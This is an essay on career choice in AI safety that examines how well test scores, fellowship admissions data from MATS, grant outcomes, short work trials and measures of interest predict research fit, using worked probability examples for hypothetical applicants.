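The correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance could lie anywhere between 0.31 and 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it even lower, at 0.22, in studies from this century. The difference between 0.31 and 0.51 is fairly small for someone choosing a career. Of two people, the one with the higher score is the better worker 60% of the time at 0.31 and 67% of the time at 0.51.

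### What a good score is worth

Suppose a signal correlates at 0.4 with the logarithm of research output, which is about as good as a structured interview, and output is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.28, as in the earlier example. Someone at the 90th percentile on the signal is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so their log output will on average be 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying by 1.28 again gives 0.66 on the log scale, and e^0.66 is about 1.9. They should therefore expect to produce about 1.9 times as much as someone at the median on the signal. By comparison, researchers who are actually at the 90th percentile of output produce 5 times as much as those at the median.

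| Percentile on the signal | Expected output, compared with someone at the median on the signal | Chance of being in the better half | Chance of being in the top tenth | Output of someone truly at that percentile, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.5 | 29% | 3% | 0.2 |
| 50th | 1 | 50% | 8% | 1 |
| 90th | 1.9 | 71% | 20% | 5 |
| 99th | 3.3 | 85% | 35% | 20 |

Doubling one's expected output is a big gain, and little other evidence would justify as large a change. But 29% of people who score at the 90th percentile will end up in the bottom half of researchers. The signal is also poor at ruling people out, since the same share of those who score at the 10th percentile will end up in the top half.

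### Entrance exams and early papers

University admissions narrow the range of test scores, much as hiring does. Sackett and colleagues describe a comparison of 174 American colleges, which admitted 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had selected on SAT scores alone, applicants' scores would have been 1.54 times as spread out as enrolled students' scores. The actual ratio was 1.2, because colleges also consider other things.

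Doctoral programmes are usually more selective. If a test correlated at 0.5 with later research among everyone who applied, and a department admitted the top tenth on that test alone, the correlation among its students would be only 0.23. The department could therefore find that entrance scores barely predict which of its students succeed, even if the scores were useful for choosing them. For Leila, a high score is better evidence when she is deciding whether to apply than when she is comparing herself with people who got in.

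Another reason to expect entrance exams to predict research less well than they predict coursework is that they test how quickly someone can learn and apply known material, but not most of Shockley's eight hurdles, such as choosing a good problem and persisting with a journal's changes.

Early papers are closer to the work, but the Q model suggested that they predict success well only as part of a long record, which newcomers rarely have. An early grant doesn't guarantee later funding either. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 scientists who had won their first major grant from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. By 2016, 57% had won another. The other 43% had failed to get new funding, despite having passed one of the hardest steps in a scientific career.

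### Do admission scores predict success at MATS?

The most detailed evidence from AI safety comes from MATS (2026), which analysed several cohorts of its applicants to decide how to choose future fellows.

In three MATS cohorts, applicants took a timed programming test from the company CodeSignal. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), a randomly chosen applicant who got in had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't 70% to 78% of the time. But among those who got in, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, which surprised MATS staff. The correlations were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02, in groups of 57 to 71 fellows. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

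That may be the right decision, but range restriction makes the evidence weaker than it looks. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, and someone who got in with a poor coding score presumably had other strengths. Suppose coding and research judgement each correlate with performance at 0.3 and are unrelated to each other among applicants. If a programme weights the two equally and admits the top tenth, the correlation between coding and performance among its fellows will be only about 0.07.

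The average across the three cohorts is about -0.09, with a margin of error from roughly -0.23 to 0.05. So 0.3 among applicants looks slightly too high, but 0.2 is still possible. A programmer with a poor score can't conclude from these results that coding doesn't matter, but an excellent score probably won't set someone apart from other fellows.

In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), MATS also tried to predict the ratings from everything it had measured in the applications. Together, these features accounted for 8% of the variation in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. These figures are probably too high, because a formula with several variables will always fit 60 people partly by luck. No single feature strongly predicted the ratings in all three cohorts, but the applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor.

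The ratings are a limited measure of success. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS found that the four scores mostly moved together, as though each mentor had formed one overall impression. A mentor's impression after a few months may not match what a fellow achieves over the next ten years.

In 2026 MATS combined its measures into one score for empirical researchers. An applicant whom at least one mentor wanted outscored an applicant whom no mentor wanted 82% of the time across the whole pool, but only 68% of the time in the final stage. This is range restriction again, since earlier rounds had already removed the weaker applicants. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found no clear relationship between the combined score and an outside work test among 87 applicants, but they too had already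 passed earlier rounds.

MATS thinks it can at best spot applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking those in the top fifth is largely guesswork. It's easy to believe that ranking the top fifth is hard, but less certain that MATS can spot those who are unlikely to succeed, because mentors almost never choose the lowest scorers, so nobody knows how they would have done.

### Scientists who just missed a grant

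*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examines what happens to people whom a selection process rejects. It uses applications for the main research grant of America's National Institutes of Health (NIH), which averaged $1.3 million over five years. The study compares 561 junior scientists whose applications scored just above the funding threshold with 623 who scored just below it. Beforehand, the two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier papers and citations.

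Over the next ten years, the scientists who had narrowly missed a grant and stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers each as the narrow winners, despite having less funding, at least at first. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. If the weakest scientists were the ones who left, the average performance of those who remained would rise even if no one improved.

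Wang and colleagues tested whether selective dropout explained the gap by removing narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which made the remaining winners look better. The near misses were still ahead, so selective dropout probably explains only part of the gap. Nobody knows what explains the rest. Better collaborators and changes of topic didn't account for it, and the researchers suggest greater effort may have played a part.

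The evidence that the setback caused the improvement isn't overwhelming. The analysis best suited to showing cause gave p-values of 0.041 and 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. After the researchers removed the extra winners, the difference in highly cited papers per person was no longer statistically significant.

Someone who has just been rejected also can't know whether they will be among those who stay. If an eighth of a group leaves and everyone else writes a fifth more highly cited papers, the group produces about as many as before. The study therefore gives little reason to welcome failure. It does give good reason not to read much into a narrow rejection, because the reviewers were dividing equally promising scientists, and the rejected ones who carried on did at least as well as those who were accepted.

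The result covers only people who had finished long scientific training and narrowly missed the threshold. It may not apply to a student whose application fell far below it.

### What placement rates leave out

Fellowships often advertise how many of their alumni work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that the rate across all the advanced fellowships is probably not much higher, and that short or remote programmes are likely to have lower rates.

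The 80% figure doesn't measure how much difference MATS made, because many of its fellows, like the Generator residents, might have found work in the field anyway. When MATS asked one cohort what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.

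Surveys also miss people who don't reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were doing alignment work, but those 72 were only 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. If half of the non-respondents were doing such work, the true rate would be 63%. MATS (2026) warns that a later survey, with 123 responses, also over-represented successful alumni.

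The placement rate also depends on the definition and the date. Among fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some related work, so the rate is 61% or 83% depending on whether related work counts. Job titles don't always show whether a job is safety work. MATS lists one former fellow's work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and classed the job as work on AI capabilities.

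A placement rate counts every job equally, but staff at MATS have said it is plausible that the top one to five scholars account for most of the programme's impact. So two fellowships could each place 80% of their alumni while one did ten times as much good as the other.

Someone deciding whether to apply would learn most from a comparison of the last people a fellowship admitted with the first people it turned away. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list in 2026, so it could run a small version of the NIH study in a few years. For now, the 80% success rate covers only people MATS chose, so a rejected applicant can infer almost nothing from it about their own chances.

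### Updating on an acceptance or a rejection

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. Roughly 600 reached the final stage and 120 got offers. Suppose Leila applies to a fellowship with the same numbers. She thinks she has a 20% chance of being in the top fifth of applicants for research ability, which is what anyone should think who knows nothing else about themselves. If the fellowship ranks people on a score that correlates with ability at 0.4, the result should change her estimate as follows:

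| Result | Share of applicants | Chance of being in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 5% | 49% |
| Rejection in the final stage | 22% | 32% |
| Rejection before the final stage | 73% | 14% |
| Rejection, stage unknown | 95% | 18% |

An offer more than doubles an applicant's estimate of her research ability, but a rejection barely lowers it if she doesn't know how far she got, because nearly everyone is rejected, including most of the strongest applicants. If she was rejected after reaching the final stage, she should rate her research ability higher than she did before applying, even if she is disappointed.

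If five fellowships like this one rejected Leila without telling her at which stage, and their errors were independent, her estimate would fall only from 20% to about 13%. It should fall by less if all five read the same CV.

Criteria vary even within a single programme. MATS found that mentors working on interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models) put a lot of weight on maths and research skills, while those working on oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

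Opinions about AI may matter too. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their answers matched its own ordering. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), 15% of applicants in the top fifth on this score were wanted by a mentor, compared with 4% in the bottom fifth. The number of AI safety programmes and courses an applicant had done made almost no difference, so a rejected applicant probably shouldn't respond by doing more.

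MATS also found that repeat applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. Some have no doubt improved, but others may have been strong all along, while weaker applicants did not reapply. The NIH study has the same problem of selective dropout.

An offer affects Leila's job prospects as well as her opinion of herself. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. A fellow can therefore get a research job more easily than an equally able person who just missed out. If Leila is rejected, she may have good reason to change her plans because research jobs have become harder for her to get, even though her estimate of how well she would do them has hardly changed.

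## What can a short project reveal about fit?

Leila can also try the work herself, without waiting for a fellowship to accept her. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends starting with the test that takes the least time and reconsidering after each step. Its example of a "ladder" of tests looks like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read about the job and ask AI chatbots what it is like | 2–5 hours |
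| Talk to someone who works in the area | 2 hours |
| Ask a friend for an outside view | 2 hours |
| Talk to three more people in the area and read one or two books | 20 hours |
| Do a side project, volunteer or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks |
| Take a placement, an internship or a degree | 2–24 months |

The first four steps take less than 30 hours in total, while a two-year degree takes more than a hundred times as long. 80,000 Hours often meets people who apply straight away for a master's to try out economics, when they could have started with a textbook or a single course.

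Reading and conversations are mostly good for ruling jobs out. Leila can use them to learn what a policy adviser does all day and whether the salary would cover her student loans. 80,000 Hours notes that people tend to picture a professor lecturing in a tweed jacket and forget the hours spent alone writing papers and applying for grants. People who have hired for a job are especially worth talking to, because they can list the traits that matter most and say how she compares. But she won't have done any of the work until she starts the short project.

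### What a trial is worth

The earlier example of Dana trying research for four months assumed that the trial would reveal her fit exactly. Real trials are sometimes wrong, but they can still be worth doing.

Suppose someone's current path is worth 1 unit of good a year. A new path has a 20% chance of being a good match, worth 4 units, and an 80% chance of being a bad match, worth 0.3. On average, the new path is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.04, so the two paths are almost tied. Now suppose there is a short trial that goes well for 70% of good matches and 30% of bad ones. If 100 people in this position take it, the results will be:

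| | Trial goes well | Trial goes badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good match | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Bad match | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |
| Average value of the new path | 1.66 | 0.66 | 1.04 |

The 38 people whose trial went well should switch, and the other 62 should stay. The average over all 100 is then 0.38 × 1.66 + 0.62 × 1 = 1.25, about 20% higher than the 1.04 without the trial, even though 24 of the 38 people who switch are bad matches and 6 of the 20 good matches stay.

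Even if people do nothing useful during the trial, it is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 17% of their remaining working time, because 1.25 × 0.83 is about 1.04. That is 20 months for someone with ten years left, but only two months for someone who expects AI to make their work irrelevant in a year.

These figures assume quite an accurate trial. Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.33. If the trial were only that accurate, and went well for the same share of people, it would identify only about 56% of good matches and wrongly encourage 33% of bad ones. The average would then be 1.15, so the trial would be worth about half as much.

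A trial is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. If the current path were worth 2 units instead of 1, a good result would raise the value of the new path to only 1.66, so everyone should stay on the current path whatever the result. 80,000 Hours recommends ranking the options and then asking what information would most change the ranking.

### Projects for five roles

A test has to involve the work of the particular role. Levin originally suggested that people heading for policy should spend a few months learning technical AI safety, then softened this after a reader pointed out that months of teaching oneself machine learning could leave them worse off than learning about policy. Here are some projects that take between one and four weeks:

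| Role | Project | Evidence for fit | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Pick a claim from a recent safety paper, then design and run an experiment that could prove it wrong | Chooses sensible next steps alone and catches own mistakes | Can carry out other people's suggestions but never knows what to try next |
| Engineering | Use an AI coding agent to add a feature to a large open-source safety tool | Spots poor design in the agent's code, and the maintainers accept the change | Can't explain the code, or breaks other parts of the tool |
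| Policy | Write two short memos on a proposed AI law for a legislator's adviser, and ask someone who has worked in government to mark them | The adviser could act on the memos, and the second needs fewer corrections | Recommends something the adviser has no power to do, and makes the same mistake again |
| Operations | Run a one-day workshop for 30 people on a fixed budget | Fixes problems before guests notice them, and the hosts want the same person next time | Other people have to chase or rescue the organiser |
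| Communications | Explain one risk from AI in three short pieces for people outside the field | Strangers can accurately repeat the argument | Only friends finish the pieces, or readers come away believing something false |

The criteria for the first three roles draw on what employers told MATS Research. Besides research taste, employers wanted engineers who could find their way around a large codebase. AI agents can now do much of the coding in the first two projects, so a working result is weak evidence of a person's fit unless they made the important choices and can explain them. Much of governance work is explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports.

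There are also quicker ways to test fit for research. In an appendix to Levin's post, Aaron Scher suggests spending at least six hours on an open problem called "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows. He suggests that anyone who finds these among the worst six hours of their week should consider other work. The next steps he recommends, before any original research, are taking an introductory course, summarizing some existing research for a wider audience, and studying what leading researchers are working on. He estimates that all of this takes at least 42 hours, including the first six, and that the course alone could take 150. He describes his opinion as "highly non-expert", and Levin adds that some people dislike this particular problem but enjoy other parts of the field.

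Levin also passes on a quicker idea from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at the time worked mainly on the theory of alignment. A beginner immediately writes a complete solution to the alignment problem, asks someone why it won't work, learns whatever they need to understand the answer, and tries again. This resembles a theorist's job more than taking a course does, but beginners need someone patient enough to keep explaining what is wrong.

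People should write down what would count as a good result before they start a project. Otherwise, they can easily interpret any result as support for the hopes or doubts they already had about becoming a researcher.

Some of these projects leave out the hardest part of the job. The employers MATS interviewed thought a placement in a real policy process was far more valuable than a policy project in isolation. A good memo shows that Leila can write one, but not that she could persuade a hostile committee to act on it. In communications, audience size after a month is weak evidence of fit, since Karnofsky allows two or three years to build a following.

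### What can go wrong with a trial

Almost everyone finds new work difficult. If Leila spends most of her first week installing software, she has learned very little about how good a researcher she would be. She could ask someone who took up research a year or two ago how long the same tasks took them. If they also needed a week, her slow start is not evidence that she is a poor fit.

Sinatra and colleagues estimate that the success of a single paper depends mostly on luck in the choice of project. If Leila's experiment finds nothing, that could easily be because there was nothing to find. It is better to judge her on whether the experiment could have answered the question and whether she noticed early enough that it wasn't working.

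The quality of mentoring can make someone's fit look better or worse than it is. A very good mentor divides the problem into small pieces and corrects each mistake the same day, so almost anyone would make progress. A promising beginner might get nowhere with a mentor who is too busy to answer messages. Leila could ask how the mentor's previous students did. She could also do one part of the project without help to see whether she can work independently.

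Short projects give very little information about whether someone can put up with the dull parts of a job for years. A person who loves running a single workshop may not enjoy doing the accounts every month. Some short projects also reward the wrong skill. A weekend coding competition rewards speed, but a research engineer may spend months maintaining the same system.

### How fast is the person improving?

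Beginners start with different amounts of experience, so their rate of improvement may be a better sign of fit than their current level, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Leila may write a worse first memo than someone who has interned in a parliament, but if her fourth is as good as theirs, she is probably the more promising of the two.

Speed of improvement is hard to measure because marks depend partly on luck. Suppose a reviewer marks Leila's memos out of 10, and the marks vary with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons unrelated to her skill, such as how interesting the topic was. The difference between two marks then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, because luck affects both, so a one-point improvement from her first memo to her second is weak evidence that she is getting better. If she writes six memos and compares the average mark of the first three with that of the last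 three, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.8 points.

Someone whose first attempt went unusually badly will seem to improve quickly, because their next attempt is likely to be closer to their usual standard. Most people also learn fastest at the start, so a beginner's progress looks impressive next to that of a colleague with five years' experience. Progress therefore has to be compared among people who have put in about the same number of hours.

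Practice may not make up for slow progress. 80,000 Hours cites a 2014 meta-analysis in which the amount of deliberate practice explained about 20% of the differences in performance in fields such as chess, music and sport, but only 1% in the professions. Researchers dispute the exact figures, but the results suggest that people who practise the same amount can end up at very different levels, which is a reason to pay attention to how someone responds to practice.

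### When to stop testing

80,000 Hours suggests stopping the investigation when the best guess no longer changes, or when the time set aside for the decision runs out. Medical school is such a large commitment that it could justify months of investigation, while a job that is easy to leave needs much less. People may still feel very uncertain when they stop.

The example of the two paths shows why this can be sensible. Suppose someone's first trial went well, raising the value of the new path to 1.66, and they are considering a second, equally accurate trial. If it also goes well, they should switch. If it goes badly, the two results cancel out and the new path is back at 1.04, still slightly better than 1. They should switch in either case, so the second trial would waste their time.

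If the first trial went badly, a second could at best bring the new path back to 1.04, which is 0.04 more than staying. They should try again only if the next trial would be much more accurate or if something clearly spoiled the first, such as an absent mentor.

A best guess can also stop changing because someone keeps repeating the same kind of test. Reading a tenth blog post about policy work is unlikely to change Leila's mind, but doing policy work for a week might. It makes sense to stop testing only after trying something that could realistically have changed the best guess.

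If a choice is reversible, the best test may be to take the job. Suppose that a year in the new path would show for certain whether it is a good fit, and that returning to the old one is easy. The first year is worth 1.04 on average, and each later year is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The total over ten years is 15.4 units, compared with 12.5 for someone who does the short trial and then sticks with their choice. This works only for people who can get the new job and whose old job, or one like it, would still be available.

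Many jobs that were meant to last end up being trials. 80,000 Hours quotes a headhunting firm that had made 20,000 placements and found that around 40% of senior hires were gone within 18 months, even though the employers knew what the jobs involved and had good reason to choose carefully.

### Three months or four weeks?

AI safety employers disagree about how long a trial should last. Some told MATS in interviews that a three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

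Both views make sense, because a shorter trial can lead to a better hire even if it is less accurate. Suppose an employer can watch 20 people for three months or 90 people for four weeks, and hires whoever looks best. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will score on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 90 will score 2.5 above it. The four-week trial therefore finds a better person on average if it correlates with later performance at least three-quarters as strongly as the three-month trial. That seems plausible for a closely supervised job, but less so for one that requires independence, since few people can choose a problem, fail at it and recover within four weeks.

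Short trials let the employer see more candidates, and they let Leila try more roles. In three months she could do a four-week trial in each of research, policy and operations, instead of one long trial in research. If she has no idea which role suits her, the short trials are probably better. If she has already settled on research and wants to know whether she could lead a project, she needs the long trial, preferably on a question she chose herself.

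### Evidence on exploring and switching

There is good evidence that people learn something important by sampling different fields. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compares England, where students applied to study a particular subject, with Scotland, where they usually took several subjects for two years before choosing one. Among 1980 graduates, 49% of those from English universities took a first job outside the broad field they had studied, compared with 42% of those from Scottish universities.

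The English graduates left their subject more often than the Scots, even though they had spent longer on it and so had more to lose by leaving. After adjusting for differences between the students, Malamud puts the gap at about 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the method. If specialised skills mattered most, the English graduates should have left less often. He concludes that many of them had chosen a subject that didn't suit them, and that a better match was worth more than the skills they gave up.

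Malamud found no such gap between England and Wales, where students also specialised early, or among people with postgraduate degrees, which are specialised in both England and Scotland. These checks make it more likely that the timing of specialisation caused the difference. But he inferred match quality from whether people left their field, not from how well they did their jobs. The Scottish students also had two years to explore, so the study can't show what anyone would learn in four weeks.

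Switching has costs too. Malamud found in a companion paper, *Breadth vs. Depth*, that graduates who moved to an unrelated occupation earned less at first, though faster wage growth closed the gap after several years. That is a long time for someone who expects AI to transform their field within five years.

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university, 38.5% of which came from people trying to move to a new field. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Students who changed fields graduated more slowly, at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. They published no more papers than other students, and their papers were no better cited.

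The admissions penalty is small, about the same as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. A recommendation from someone who works in the new field seemed to remove roughly three-quarters of it, though this effect wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. So a short project could help Leila even if it tells her little about her fit, provided someone in the field sees her work and will vouch for it. Xiang and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to switch fields, and people who switched may have differed from those who didn't in ways that grades don't capture.

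Exploring may also help people who stay in one profession. Artists, film directors and scientists often do their best work in streaks. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 directors and 20,040 scientists, and found that a streak was more likely to begin when someone had worked on varied topics or styles and then concentrated on one. For scientists who did this, the chance was 19.2% above the baseline, so a 10% chance would become about 12%. The chance was below the baseline when people explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first.

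This doesn't show that exploring causes success. A scientist who stumbles on a promising idea will drop everything else to work on it, which would produce the same pattern. The scientists were also changing topics within science, not trying out management or journalism. The topic they eventually focused on was less likely to be the one they had explored most recently. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scientists were weighing several possibilities, so it may help Leila to keep her first trial in mind while she is excited about her third.

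The value of changing topics may also depend on how fast the field is moving. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that machine-learning researchers who stuck more closely to their earlier work tended to publish more, but that their work had less impact after deep learning took off in 2013. This too is only a correlation, but AI safety is changing at least as fast as machine learning was then.

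In the closest thing to a randomised experiment on quitting, the economist Steven Levitt invited people who were struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin on his website. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. For important decisions, people whose toss came up in favour of a change were 11 percentage points more likely to make it. Six months later they were also happier on average, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, that gap must come from the roughly 11% whose choice it changed, which implies that changing made them about 2.2 points happier.

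80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* concludes that anyone who is genuinely unsure whether to quit their job probably should. The study suggests that people in that position are too cautious, but the effect was unclear after two months, and many participants never answered the six-month survey. The estimated effect of quitting a job was 5.2 points, plus or minus about 4.5. The estimate for going back to school, which is closer to what Leila might do, was almost exactly zero, and equally consistent with a two-point gain and a two-point loss.

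The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's books and podcast who were willing to let a coin decide, so other people might react differently. Levitt measured happiness, not how well people did their new jobs. His results give someone who is still torn after testing a reason to make the change, but they don't show whether the new job will be a better fit.

### Who can afford an unpaid trial?

A project of one to four weeks takes roughly 40 to 160 hours. A student with a free summer can finish it within a month. Someone with a full-time job and five spare hours a week would need two to seven months and would be working while tired, so their results may look worse than the student's even if they would be better at the job.

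Employers who treat unpaid projects as proof of commitment are partly selecting people with savings, or with parents who can support them. Emily Marais, the web designer who redesigned pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, could do so because she kept up her commercial work. Someone with children and a job with fixed hours might be just as committed but have no project to show an employer.

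Other ways to get some of the same information take less effort. 80,000 Hours suggests applying for lots of jobs as an experiment, since employers have seen who succeeds and do most of the assessment. A first application form often takes less than two hours. Dana could also volunteer to test an AI tool that her current employer is thinking of buying, which would give her paid practice at designing an evaluation.

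The organisation could also pay for the trial. 80,000 Hours thinks a trial position of a couple of months can be ideal, because the employer and the candidate both want to find out quickly whether the job is a good fit. But even a well-paid four-week trial is out of reach for someone who would have to resign to take it. A paid weekend task reveals less about each person, but people who can't leave their jobs can do it too.

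## How much should interest and motivation count?

A trial will also show Leila how much she likes the work. If she says she loved her four weeks of research, she could mean she enjoyed daily tasks such as debugging code and interpreting results. She could also mean that the work felt worthwhile because she cares about making AI safer, or that she liked thinking of herself as a researcher and having the status of one.

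Enjoying the daily tasks is the best guide to which role suits Leila. She would care about AI risk just as much in a policy job, so caring about it is a reason to prefer AI safety to another field but hardly helps her choose between two jobs within it. Liking the idea of a job is a poor guide, because people can like the idea of being a researcher without having done any research. To check whether she likes the work or only the idea of it, she could write down each evening which hours she would happily repeat, and ask whether she would still want the job if she could never tell anyone about it.

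### Interest and performance

Psychologists usually measure interest with a questionnaire about the activities people like. They sort the answers into six broad types, such as artistic, social and enterprising, and compare them with the kind of work a job involves. *Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) pooled 60 studies and found that the match between person and job predicted performance better than interest alone. *Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011), which pooled 74 studies, had reached a different view of how much the match matters, so *Interest congruence and performance* (Nye and colleagues, 2017) revisited the question with 92 studies.

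Other psychologists study intrinsic motivation, which means doing a task because it is enjoyable in itself. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport or exercise. The last column of the table uses Dunlap's formula.

| Measure | Outcome | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer performs better | Source |
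|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between interests and job | Performance | 0.32 | 60% | Nye and colleagues, 2017 |
| Interest alone | Performance | 0.16 | 55% | Nye and colleagues, 2017 |
| One interest scale | Job performance | 0.14 | 54% | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
| One interest scale | Performance in training | 0.26 | 58% | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
| Intrinsic motivation | Performance at work | 0.34 | 61% | Cerasoli and colleagues |
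| Intrinsic motivation | Quality of performance | 0.35 | 61% | Cerasoli and colleagues |
| Intrinsic motivation | Quantity of performance | 0.26 | 58% | Cerasoli and colleagues |

The best of these figures are about as high as the one for work samples in the hiring research, so interest is worth taking seriously. But they don't justify Cerasoli and colleagues' conclusion that people who enjoy a task would rarely do it poorly. At a correlation of 0.34, about 16% of those who enjoy their work more than the median person would be in the bottom quarter for performance, compared with 25% of people in general.

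The 0.34 figure may also be too high. Across all settings, the correlation was 0.39 when performance was rated subjectively and 0.26 when it was measured objectively. People who enjoy their work may overrate their own performance, and managers may overrate enthusiastic staff. The workplace studies also covered only 13,583 of the 212,468 participants, and more than half of the total came from a single study of schoolchildren.

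Interest seems to matter less for job satisfaction than people expect. In 2013, 80,000 Hours' *How important is fitting in at work?* described a review that found no correlation between the two and reported that different ways of measuring how well jobs matched people's interests gave different results. Kevin Hoff and colleagues later reviewed 105 studies with 39,602 participants. According to Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*, they found a link, but a weaker one than most people assume. Hoff thinks supervisors, colleagues and pay also matter, and that if these are good, someone may be very satisfied in any job they don't hate. He thinks interest matters more for performance than for satisfaction.

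### Why the match scores may be too low

Most people in a job chose it, so they are more interested in it than the general public. This is range restriction again, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues didn't correct for it. If the interests of people in a job are 70% as varied as those of everyone who might have considered it, a correlation of 0.14 among the job-holders corresponds to 0.20 in the wider group, and 0.26 to 0.36.

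The right correction for studying only people already in a job probably differs between jobs. *Computer science work and interest profiles* (Su, Putka and Rounds, 2023) cites research on more than 100 American occupations, which found that people's interests vary a lot within most of them, so the correction should usually be small. But physicists' interests were among the most alike, and if AI safety researchers resemble physicists, studying only people already in the field would hide much of the effect of interest.

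The other reason to expect a larger effect is that the existing measures of fit are "very broad and crude", as Nye writes in *Employees' interests predict how they will perform on the job* (2012). They use only six types, so someone who proves theorems about AI and someone who runs experiments on it would probably get much the same score, although one could easily hate the other's job. *Misfit matters*, a paper on job satisfaction, adds that earlier studies rarely distinguished between a job with too little of what someone likes and a job with too much of it. Dana, who likes working with people, might be unhappy either alone at a screen all day or in nine meetings a day.

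This kind of questionnaire is therefore less useful for choosing between AI safety roles than a list of what people in each job did last week.

### Does interest create skill, or skill create interest?

People tend to enjoy what they are good at, and Cerasoli and colleagues admit there is a strong possibility that motivation and performance influence each other. Dana may like managing projects partly because ten years of practice have made it easy for her.

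The correlation between interest and performance may come mostly from skill creating interest. That hardly affects the prediction for someone who already knows the work. If Dana enjoys managing projects because she is good at it, her enjoyment is still evidence that she is good at it. But a beginner's interest can't yet reflect skill, so Leila's excitement about a job she has never done would be very weak evidence of how well she would do it. Dana's enjoyment of her present job would also make research look worse by comparison than it would after a few years of practicing it.

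The best way to find out whether interest causes performance is to raise people's interest and see whether they do better. Several experiments have come close to this by changing what students believe about where interests come from.

### Found or developed?

Paul O'Keefe, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton ran five experiments with 470 participants on whether people think interests are fixed and waiting to be found, or develop with time and effort. Stanford News' *Instead of ‘finding your passion,’ try developing it, Stanford scholars say* (2018) describes two of the results. Students who thought interests were fixed were less open to an article outside their own area (technology or the humanities). In another experiment, a video about black holes fascinated most students, but they lost interest within minutes of starting a difficult scientific article on the same subject, and the drop was greatest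 among those who thought interests were fixed.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that these students took difficulty as a sign that the subject wasn't for them after all. A newcomer to research could make the same mistake in the first week of a trial, when almost everything is difficult. However, losing interest in one article is very different from giving up a career.

The follow-up studies lasted longer. In one, about 750 new liberal arts students in Singapore took a 30-minute online module on either how interests develop or study skills. University of Exeter's *Liberal arts students taught to adopt ‘growth mindset of interest’ perform better* reports that those who learned about interests were more interested in their compulsory maths and science courses at the end of the year and got better grades. The effect was largest among students who had said they weren't "a maths or science person".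 O'Keefe then tried the idea on science students who had to study the arts in a two-year pre-university programme, described in Jönköping University's *MMTC Researcher Co-Authors Study on Mindset Intervention* (2025). University of Exeter's *Science students develop interest in arts following brief intervention* reports that they too became more interested in the arts.

O'Keefe took part in all of these studies, so they aren't independent replications. *A Growth Mind-Set Intervention Improves Interest but Not Academic Performance* describes a similar experiment, which tested a four-session online course on 491 computer science students at seven universities. The students became more interested in the subject, but there was no significant overall effect on their grades. Greater interest therefore doesn't reliably lead to better work, and the module in Singapore may have raised grades in some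 other way, for example by making students less likely to give up.

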